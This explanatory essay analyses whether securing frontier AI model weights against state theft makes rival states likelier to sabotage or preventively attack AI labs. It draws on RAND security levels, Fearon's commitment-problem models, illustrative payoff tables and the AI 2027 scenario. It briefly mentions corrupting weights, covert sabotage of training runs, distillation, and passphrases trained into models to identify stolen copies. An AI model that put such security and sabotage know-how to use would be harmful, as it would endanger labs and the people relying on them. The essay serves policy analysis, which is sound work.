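# Whether hardening frontier AI labs against theft pushes rival states toward sabotage or preemption

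## What is the claim that protecting AI models from theft could provoke attacks?

Frontier labs are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable AI models. These models are targets for theft because they are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and the best-equipped thieves work for governments. Most advice to the labs is to improve their security quickly. Some strategists argue that if security becomes good enough to stop a rival state from stealing the leading model, that state may feel shut out of a technology that could decide its future, and may turn to sabotage, threats or open attack.

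The argument involves a leader, the state whose labs are ahead, and a rival, the state that is behind and might steal, sabotage or attack. In most writing on the subject, the leader is the United States and the rival is China.

### What there is to steal

A thief would want the file containing a model's weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission.

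RAND, an American policy research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why the weights file deserves more protection than anything else a lab owns. The weights are the product of costly computing power, data and research. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids that expense. The thief would still need chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might infer it from them anyway.

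Running a model for one user takes few chips (RAND put the cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of a word), but a state that wants millions of copies working at once needs a great many. A rival short of chips could steal the best model in the world and still be far behind in what it can do with it.

A state might steal a model's weights to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a list he says he wrote in a hurry, rates this motive above ordinary commercial ones. A lab may use a model internally, before release, to speed up its research. If that model made AI research five times faster, a hypothetical figure of Banerjee's, a lagging country that stole it could get the same speedup and perhaps jump ahead. A thief could also train away the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons work, or sell it to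 another government. But a thief would learn little from the weights about how the lab trained the model, and the weights lose much of their value when freely available models are only a couple of months behind.

A more concrete motive emerged in December 2026. US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). An intelligence service would want that capability even though the officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread.

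### How well the labs protect it

Hardening means making model weights and research secrets harder to steal. Protection against bombs and drones is separate and is called "physical hardening." The field's common scale comes from RAND's 2024 report, which sets out five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | Typical measures |
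|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Access to weights only through copy-resistant software, two independent layers of security |
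| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The last two rows differ in how much priority the state gives the operation. A leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but it concentrates its best people and tools on the handful that SL5 covers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, credit these attackers with expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved in 2024 and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every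 attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Outside assessments since then mostly put the leading labs around the middle of the scale. *Security*, a talk from about 2025, warned that the labs had no protection against a state that made them a priority target and were not on track to have SL5 available. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the labs' security as roughly equivalent to SL3, with a few SL4 measures. The same essay reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release.

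The most recent assessment is slightly worse. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither fully reaches SL3. Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its defenses were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. As far as outsiders can tell, a capable and determined state can still hope to steal an American model.

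### Why defenders often aim at delay

Serious analysts don't claim that a hardened lab will stay secure forever. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop "most" top-priority operations. A usable definition of state-proof security therefore needs a probability and a period, such as an 80% chance that a rival's best effort fails for two years.

Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the main drawback of security is lost speed. When fewer researchers have access to a model, fewer people can improve it, and in 2025, when he was writing, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A lab that halved its pace for the sake of security would lose the lead it was guarding. He instead aims to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. He thinks this is feasible because the files are so big and almost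 nobody, even inside a lab, has to handle them directly. A lab can cap the rate at which data leaves the building. For example, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to pass through a channel limited to one megabyte per second, which gives somebody time to notice the theft.

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights, since an employee can memorize them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found that protecting them at the highest levels would require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Better methods also mean that even perfect secrecy about weights would only delay rivals. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace holds, matching a model that only the leader can train today will take an eighth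 of the computing power in two years.

Hardening therefore gives the leader lead time, a period in which it has a capability that the rival lacks. The critique concerns what the rival might do during that period.

### Prevention, preemption, sabotage and coercion

Strategists distinguish two reasons for striking first. A preventive attack aims to stop another state from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Bombing a data center would be preventive if the attacker feared that next year's model might give its owner military dominance, and preemptive if the model inside seemed to be hours away from launching a crippling cyberattack. Writers on AI often use "preemption" for both, but a state that fears being shut out is nearly always worried about its rival's later strength, which points toward prevention.

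Sabotage is deliberate damage to an AI project short of open attack, whether by hacking, insiders, tampered supplies or physical means. The standard precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Coercion uses threats instead. For example, a rival might threaten to attack the power grid of the country leading in AI unless that country halts a training run or admits inspectors. If the threat works, the rival doesn't have to attack. A state can use both methods, and limited sabotage can make a later threat more believable.

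### The critique in five premises

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave the earliest prominent version. They warned that trying to close every avenue of espionage against the most capable states would be ineffective and self-destructive and would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". MAIM, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is their proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The drastic measures they had in mind included removing Chinese nationals from American labs and moving the remaining staff to an isolated site. They did not explain in that passage how the escalation would happen. The other early statement, a brief online forum post, was about racing rather than attack. Its argument was that secure weights make winning the race to advanced AI more valuable and losing it worse, so both sides have more reason to race.

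Neither text sets the argument out step by step. Written in full, it needs five premises.

1. The rival fears what the leader will do with its AI. At the extreme it fears a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist its holder.
2. Theft would have eased that fear, by giving the rival much the same capability soon afterwards.
3. Hardening takes theft away, and no other route to the capability replaces it in time.
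4. With theft gone, sabotage or attack is the rival's next best option, ahead of building its own model, negotiating, or living with the gap.
5. The rival can bear the costs of sabotage or attack, including retaliation.

If all five hold, the leader's extra lead time comes with a higher risk of escalation. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and different evidence bears on each.

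What rival governments say and do about American models can show whether they fear them, and there is already some evidence that they do. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. But Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and the first danger he listed was to political security, through rumors and harmful content. His remarks show real alarm, but well short of a fear that the United States is about to become too powerful to resist.

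The claim that theft would calm the rival depends partly on whether the rival has enough chips, since a stolen model it can barely run would offer little reassurance. The most useful historical case is the Soviet theft of atomic secrets in the 1940s, in which the Soviets got much of what they were after.

The premise that looks weakest in 2026 is that hardening shuts the rival out. By their own security ratings, the labs have not hardened that far, so an attack on AI infrastructure today is poor evidence of how a rival would behave once theft became impossible. Securing the weights also leaves a rival other ways to get similar capabilities. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers a September 2026 warning from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that Chinese companies are distilling American frontier models, which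 means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. Distillation gives the copier something less than the original, and Brundage doubts that it will always be enough, but it doesn't require stealing the weights. China's own labs are also close behind. Moonshot, a Chinese company, concedes that its openly released Kimi K3 trails the top American models but claims that it beats some frontier models in certain categories. A rival in that position has less to gain from theft and less reason to panic when theft fails.

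Judging whether a rival would turn to sabotage or attack requires knowing how well sabotage works against a lab already secured against theft, and how states have reacted in the past when denied a technology. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights on the same rung of their example escalation ladder as covert attacks that degrade a training run, below open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. That makes moving from theft to covert sabotage seem like a small step. It also suggests a problem for the claim that hardening provokes attacks, because an intruder who can reach the weights to copy them may also be able to corrupt them. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage together. If the same defenses stop all three, hardening blocks covert sabotage as well as theft and leaves the rival with more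 overt and riskier forms of sabotage.

The premise about the consequences for the rival of attacking concerns deterrence. It depends on how the leading state would respond and whether the rival's leaders would believe it would respond that way. Studies of preventive war and experiments with decision-makers offer relevant evidence.

The claim depends on comparing the attacks that would happen if models were hard to steal with those that would happen if they were easy to steal. If a rival is so frightened that it would attack even after stealing a copy, hardening did not cause the attack. Only attacks that theft would have averted count against hardening, and these have to be weighed against the attacks it prevents by making theft harder.

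### The opposing view

People who want stronger security reasonably reply that a lab can't leave its models open to theft by China alone. If a foreign intelligence service can easily steal a model, criminals or terrorists may be able to steal it too, and anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. Nobody can undo the theft once copies have spread. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this argument. They consider the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction potentially a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, and they want labs to be secure against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders.

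The critique applies to SL4 and SL5, the upper levels of RAND's scale, where the attackers are states. Hardly anyone in this debate objects to a solid SL3.

Nevo, however, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable. If so, defenses that stop a criminal gang this year may not stop one next year, and a lab would need security strong enough to stop a state just to keep gangs out. A state that steals a model may also fail to guard it, or may sell it. Successful theft gives the thief more means to steal. A leading state that tolerated theft to keep the peace would be helping its rival's AI program, with no promise of restraint in return.

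## Why might a rival that cannot steal a model be more willing to attack?

War harms both sides, so two states that can both foresee roughly how a war would end should prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. The leading explanation for why states sometimes fight preventive wars anyway is the commitment problem, which is also the main basis for the critique of hardening.

### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

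A declining state may attack a rising one because it can't trust the rising state to keep its promises. The usual explanation is that the declining state would rather fight now than later, when it will be weaker. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that this is incomplete, because the rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak and so has every reason to offer concessions, now and in the future, that make peace the better choice. But once the rising state is stronger, it can stop honoring the future concessions, and no court or police force has the power to hold it to them. The declining state knows this in advance, so the offer doesn't reassure it.

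Fearon put the argument into a small model. Two states share a prize worth 1 every year, forever. Each year state A, which is rising, proposes a division. State B accepts it or goes to war, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A would win with probability p₁ this year and with a higher probability, p₂, from next year. War costs B an amount c, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight B gives to next year compared with this one. The most A can do to keep the peace this year is to hand B everything. From next year it will demand as much as its new strength allows. B does better by attacking now whenever

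δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10, that war costs B 2, and that A has a 40% chance of winning today. If B attacks now, it can expect 60% of 10, minus 2, which is 4. If A's chance will jump to 70% next year, B attacks, because even if it gets the whole prize this year, A will leave it only 0.1 a year after that, for a total of 1.9. If A's chance will rise only to 45%, B keeps 0.35 a year after the first year, for a total of 4.15, so it accepts the offer.

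In this model, B is the declining state, and it "fears the peace it will have to accept", as Fearon puts it. It doesn't expect A to attack it later. Neither state is mistaken or bent on conquest, and they agree about who would win.

Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared how powerful Russia's military would become. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

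### Why the size and speed of the shift matter

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war, and that it prevents any bargain when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what peace leaves over once each side has received what it could have won by fighting. A rising state can use that surplus to compensate its rival for a gradual shift, but a sudden one would require it to concede more than it can before it becomes strong enough to stop making concessions.

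For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition becomes very simple. Let Δ be the rise in A's chance of winning and d the fraction of the prize that a war destroys. B fights if

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, B fights when it expects A's chances of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no increase would be large enough to make B fight.

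That looks reassuring for nuclear powers, whose wars could destroy far more than half of what is at stake, but only if the weakened state keeps some leverage after the shift. In Powell's model it does, because its stronger neighbor would also lose from a war and will concede a little to avoid one. If a decisive strategic advantage let the leader win later at almost no cost to itself, waiting might leave the rival with nothing, and even a very destructive war today could then look better.

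Advanced AI also weakens the usual penalties for breaking a promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, notes that a state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and military cooperation, but that nobody could impose such losses on a state with a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds the same difficulty with a US promise not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning to destroy them as independent states. The penalty for breaking that promise would have to exceed everything an aggressive government could gain. Otherwise, such a government could act restrained until it had the advantage. Even a sincere promise might not last, since new officials may take over, or the same officials may change their aims once they are able to dominate.

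### Shifts in power that a state chooses

In Fearon's model A simply grows stronger, as a country with a fast-growing economy might. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come instead from military investments, which a government decides to make. Because the investment is a choice, a rival that can see it perfectly deters it with the threat of preventive war, and peace prevails. If the rival might miss the investment, a government may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that any such project exists.

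An AI project is an investment of this kind. A government can start, slow or stop one, so a rival's threat to attack could influence its decision. The theory also suggests a second way hardening could raise the risk of war. Measures that protect the weights from theft may also keep a rival from finding out what a lab is building, and in Debs and Monteiro's account, war results from hidden projects. This danger is separate from the effect of the rival being unable to steal the model, because a lab could in principle prevent copying while letting the rival see how capable the model is.

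### How theft slows the shift

Fearon mentions a solution to the commitment problem that is directly relevant to theft. If states can transfer the sources of military power, a rising state may give some away to make an attack on it less attractive. Under the old European practice of "compensation," a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbors gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to give them less reason to fight.

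Theft resembles compensation that the rival takes for itself. If the leader trains a model that would shift the balance of power by 30 points, and the rival has a working stolen copy a few months later, the lasting shift may be only a few points. A rival with a copy doesn't have to rely on the leader's promise to share the model after winning, which could never be credible.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this effect to argue that a race is less likely to end in a decisive strategic advantage than supporters of racing think. They add that operations less ambitious than stealing the weights can also remove a substantial part of a lead. They acknowledge that the effect may not last, because developers might use AI to improve their security until it reliably stops cyberattacks.

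*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would carry a significant risk of war between great powers. It allows for a few exceptions, including a race so close that the rival believes it can win. A rival that regularly steals the leader's work has better grounds for that belief than one that can't.

Theft is an unreliable form of compensation, though. Neighbors who received territory in a settlement could see what they had gained, but a rival that stole last year's model can't be sure of stealing next year's, because the leader may fix its security at any time. Theft therefore calms a rival only to the extent that its government expects to keep stealing models and expects the copies to be good enough.

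### A simple model of the rival's choice

The following model is this text's own illustration. It uses round, made-up numbers, and none of them is an estimate. A rival decides whether to strike at the leader's project, where "strike" covers anything from sabotage to bombing. Its choice depends on six quantities:

- q, the probability that the project gives the leader a decisive advantage
- D, the rival's loss if that happens and it has no copy
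- t, the probability that the rival succeeds in stealing the model
- r, the share of the loss that remains after a successful theft
- s, the probability that a strike stops the project
- C, the cost of a strike to the rival, including any retaliation

Suppose that the rival waits and the project succeeds. The rival loses D if its theft fails and rD if its theft works. Averaging over all the possibilities, waiting costs it qD[1 − t(1 − r)]. A strike removes that expected loss with probability s, and the rival pays C whether or not the strike works. So it strikes if

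s·q·D·[1 − t(1 − r)] > C

In this example, q is 0.2 and D is 100. At first, r is 0.25, so a stolen copy spares the rival three quarters of the loss, and s is 0.5. Hardening cuts the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.1.

| Situation | t | r | s | Expected benefit of striking | If C = 6 | If C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft is easy | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | Waits | Waits |
| Hardening stops most theft | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 9.25 | Strikes | Waits |
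| Hardening also makes strikes less likely to work | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 5.55 | Waits | Waits |
| Theft is easy, but a copy helps little | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.2 | Strikes | Waits |
| Hardening stops most theft of a copy that helps little | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.9 | Strikes | Waits |

The top two rows illustrate the critique. The leader's project becomes no more likely to succeed and would do no more harm to a rival without a copy. But the benefit of striking more than doubles, so a rival facing a cost of 6 switches from waiting to attacking.

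### What has to be true for hardening to provoke a strike

Hardening makes a rival much more willing to attack only if a stolen copy would bring it close to parity. In the bottom two rows it wouldn't, so hardening hardly changes anything. The rival strikes at a cost of 6 in both cases, because theft never reassured it much. A state that could steal a model but lacked the chips to run it widely would be near this end of the range, as would one whose copy arrived after the leader had already used its advantage.

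The rival also has to lack other ways of catching up. Strictly, t should be the chance of getting something close to the leader's model by any route, including distillation and the rival's own research. If those routes kept t at 0.6 after hardening, the rival would gain 5.5 by striking and lose 6, so it would still wait.

With these numbers, preventing theft makes the rival strike only if the losses it would suffer for striking are between 4 and 9.25. Below that range, the rival strikes even when theft is easy. Deniable sabotage that exposes the rival to little loss may fall there, in which case the rival would both steal and sabotage, whatever the labs did about security. Above the range, the rival holds back whether or not it can steal. If striking meant a loss of 30, it would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to work, because the rival expects to lose only 20 if it neither steals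 nor strikes. Retaliation by a nuclear power could easily push the losses from an open attack that high.

The effect of hardening also depends on how afraid the rival is. With the cost fixed at 6, hardening changes the decision only if the rival puts the chance of a decisive advantage between about 13% and 30%. Below that range the rival waits whether or not the lab is hardened, and above it the rival strikes either way. Hardening can therefore tip a rival into attacking only if it is already close to doing so.

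Finally, hardening makes a rival more willing to attack only if strikes remain fairly likely to work. In the table's third row, the same security measures also cut the chance of a successful strike, s, from 0.5 to 0.3. The rival then waits at a cost of 6 but still strikes at a cost of 5, so some of the provocation remains. It disappears once s falls to about 0.22, a cut of a little over half. Hardening in this example cuts the chance of theft by seven eighths, so a lab's defenses could be noticeably worse against sabotage than against theft and still leave the rival no keener to strike than before.

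This is a demanding condition for the critique, though how far real defenses against theft also stop sabotage is an engineering question outside the model. Those defenses would do little against a missile, so for an open attack s might stay the same, and deterrence would depend almost entirely on C.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the six quantities as known, but real leaders would have to guess at all of them. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on models of this type, relaxes the usual assumption that states can foresee shifts in power. When states must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. For AI, the guesswork is worse than usual. Patell and Guest note that an adversary may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, that the United States is about to get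 one, and that it would use one to destroy other states. Each doubt makes waiting look safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which in the model means a very low q. They also think the danger would rise sharply if the other side's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

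Misperception can also work in the other direction, changing the rival's estimates of q and t when the project itself has not changed. A rival might overrate the leader's model, or read a security program as a sign that the lab has built something worth hiding. Either error would raise its estimate of q. It might also believe that its spies have failed when the leader has nothing new to steal, which would lower its estimate of t.

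There may be several rivals. If one state steals an AI model and keeps it to itself, the theft does nothing to reassure the others, who may now fear two states instead of one. On the other hand, a strike by any of them would protect them all, so each has some reason to let another strike and bear the consequences. Which effect would be larger can't be determined from the theoretical model.

The model also gives the rival only one move. In reality, hardening takes years and a rival can see it coming. A state that expects theft and sabotage to become much harder may decide to act while both still work. This is Fearon's logic again, applied to the rival's ability to interfere with the project. Using the numbers above, suppose everyone knows that hardening will cut t to 0.1 and s to 0.3 next year. If attacking has a cost of 6, the finished defenses would deter an attack. But if theft before the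 deadline would yield only an outdated model, the rival's best time to attack is now, while s is still 0.5 and the expected benefit is 9.25. The transition to strong security could therefore be more dangerous than either the weak security before it or the strong security after it.

The model also leaves out the leader's reactions, and this omission favors the critique. The leader could offer concessions, slow its project down or speed it up. If secure weights encourage the leader to race, as the forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests, q would rise and increase the risk of a strike.

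More importantly, the leader may respond to theft with force of its own, whereas the model above assumes that easy theft prevents some attacks and causes none. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing games about a race to advanced AI, in which players stole weights or algorithmic secrets in game after game. The paper concludes that failing to secure advanced AI systems is among the most likely triggers of conventional or nuclear war late in a race. Such games show what players find plausible, but they can't establish how governments would behave. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war over advanced AI unlikely overall, but relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. A leader whose model has just been stolen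 might fit that description.

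## Would tolerating theft make war less likely?

If strong security can push a rival toward attack, the implied remedy is to leave the best models where it can steal them, or at least to forgo the expensive defenses that would keep a state out. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. Adversaries may keep pace with the project if their espionage works, which defeats its purpose, but the project may provoke military intervention if espionage fails. They add that extreme security would probably concentrate the work, so that a single attack could do more damage. They conclude that neither side should race, and they don't recommend leaving the weights exposed. A government that intends to race anyway still has to decide how much theft to tolerate.

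### How theft could slow a race

Jordan's *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a strong reason to hurry. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The real world lies somewhere between these extremes, and each improvement in security moves it toward the second.

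If the rival can expect to get a copy of the weights, both sides have less at stake in the race, and so less reason to cut corners or fight. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would necessarily let one country dominate the world, partly because China could probably steal the weights and stay competitive even if its own industry couldn't keep up. A commenter defending the MAIM proposal replied to the essay that stealing weights is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states. On that view, a frightened rival could steal the weights instead of resorting to destructive sabotage.

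Jordan noted that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI, even though state hackers could almost certainly steal a model from any of the three biggest labs. This fits poorly with the racing argument that easy theft discourages investment. Banerjee offers a likely explanation. A state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to compete with the original developer on price, and the developer could respond by releasing something better. Theft by a foreign government may therefore cost the lab little revenue. Investors can keep funding the race even if spies can steal the weights, so any calming effect of tolerating theft has to work mainly on governments, which care about the military balance.

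### Adding theft to models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, reduce the race to a game that makes this logic easy to test. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as an AI system that escapes control or a conflict between great powers. A country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, when

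(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other holds back. When that gain exceeds c, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. When it is smaller than c, mutual restraint becomes stable too, but only if each country trusts the other, because the best reply to an accelerating rival is still to accelerate.

The game does not include theft. The closest the study comes is a remark, in a list of possible extensions, that a laggard might benefit from the first mover's efforts, which would change both countries' choices. Theft is easy to add, though, since it lowers the winner's payoff, A, and raises the loser's, B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x is 0.3, c is 10, and without theft A is 100 and B is 20. If the loser steals the winner's model, B rises to 60 and A falls to 80.

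| Situation | US gain from accelerating first | China's gain from accelerating first | Outcome when c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can steal | 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16 | 16 | Both accelerate |
| Either country can steal | 0.2 × (80 − 60) = 4 | 4 | Both hold back if they trust each other |
| Only China can steal | 0.2 × (80 − 20) = 12 | 0.2 × (100 − 60) = 8 | Both accelerate |

The racing argument is much stronger when both sides can steal. If only China can, the United States still faces the full loss from coming second, so it accelerates, and China has to follow. With these numbers, theft would have to reduce an American winner's payoff of 100 by more than 30 before the United States had any reason to hold back. People who worry about hardening usually have Chinese theft from American labs in mind, but leaving those labs exposed would do less to slow the race if a Chinese project were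 well protected.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn returns on smaller advances until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably some way off and if a country that accelerates alone earns little extra income before then. Theft could help meet the second condition, because if one country sprinted ahead, its rival would copy the smaller advances too.

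RAND's other recent model gives a more pessimistic result. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Competition worsens when the game is repeated, or when Root adds preemptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds cumulative dangers, such as misuse and proliferation. Root's summary doesn't list theft as a factor, so the result doesn't show whether a state that could steal would still choose sabotage.

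### What a leader might do to a thief

Theft may give the leader more reason to fight, although the racing argument assumes that a leader who has lost its lead has less to fight over. A rival fears the leader's growth because the leader can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, and a leader watching a thief catch up has the same reason to fear the thief. After the theft, the leader can expect to bargain from strength only until the thief has its copy running at scale, rather than for as long as its lead would otherwise have lasted. Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union on similar grounds, before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. The leader may also be better placed to attack than the rival ever was, since for the moment it has the better AI. The previous section's inequality covered only the rival's decision to strike, so the risk of war also depends on a decision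 by the leader that the inequality leaves out.

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario published in April 2025, illustrates how a successful theft could lead to escalation. In February 2027 China steals a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, an invented American company. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the invented Chinese company that now has the model. They do little serious damage because China has already gathered 40% of its AI computing power at a hardened site with no outside connections. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort.

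The same story also supports the critics of hardening. After detecting the theft, the Americans tighten security until they catch the last Chinese spy. China is two months behind, and its officials expect the gap to grow. The doves among them want to try harder to steal the weights again, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan, whose factories supply more than 80% of America's AI chips. Tighter American security is therefore closing off theft, the peaceful option.

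The scenario is not evidence, since its writers chose each step because it seemed plausible, and they warn that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026. But it does expose a weakness in tolerating theft. If the leader in AI discovers a theft, it is likely to harden its security, so the rival may get one copy and then be shut out, which is what theft was supposed to prevent. In the scenario, China's leaders expect only one chance and wonder whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one.

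According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody outside government has a real case to learn from. Role-playing games are a poor substitute, but they suggest that timing matters. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, victims of theft often found out only near the end of the game, when it seemed that all their earlier success might have been for nothing. A government that discovered a theft late in a real race would have very little time to choose between negotiation and force.

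A thief could try to avoid the crisis by keeping its copy hidden, but Banerjee points out that a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and later use it to recognize a stolen copy offered to the public. A state that kept the model inside its own agencies would run less risk of exposure but would also benefit less from it.

### Whether theft makes the leader hurry

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could wipe out years of advantage and make racing worse, while Jordan's argument predicts the opposite. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives a reason for that warning. In one model of technological races, safety is greatest when the leading project is far enough ahead to spend resources on it. Spies tend to shrink that lead and increase hostility between the competitors, which makes accidents more likely.

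Theft can either slow the race or speed it up, depending on what is stolen and when. If everyone expects a rival to steal the finished model, finishing first is worth less, so there is less reason to hurry. If spies steal work in progress, the rival gets closer while finishing first keeps much of its value, so the leader has to speed up. Today's spies can do both. To slow the race, a policy of tolerating theft would therefore need to let the finished model leak while protecting the research that led to it. That is nearly the reverse of what labs find practical, since weights are easier to guard than ideas.

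A leader that expects to lose its advantage soon may also be tempted to use it at once. It might demand concessions while it can still back them with force, or send its new model into the rival's military networks. If a brief advantage is enough for the leader to get a decisive result before the thief has a working copy, the prospect of theft doesn't make winning much less valuable, and it gives the leader a deadline. A rival that knew this would have reason to act before the leader's model was ready.

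Theft also gives the rival new weapons. Officials in *AI 2027* value Agent-2 mostly for hacking. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. A state with such a model could use it to attack power grids or the labs themselves, so tolerating theft to prevent sabotage might make sabotage easier.

The leader also can't choose who ends up with the weights. Banerjee guesses that another government might pay the thief more than $100 million for a leading model, though he isn't sure it would be worth that much. He thinks a state probably wouldn't publish what it stole, because admitting the theft would hurt it diplomatically. But a resale or a second theft would be enough to give a third power the model.

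### Why a stolen copy may not bring parity

In *AI 2027*, a stolen copy doesn't make the rival feel safe, which is the benefit that might make all these dangers worth accepting. DeepCent gets Agent-2 running and improves it, but works at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. China has 10% of the world's computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and American companies together have 70%.

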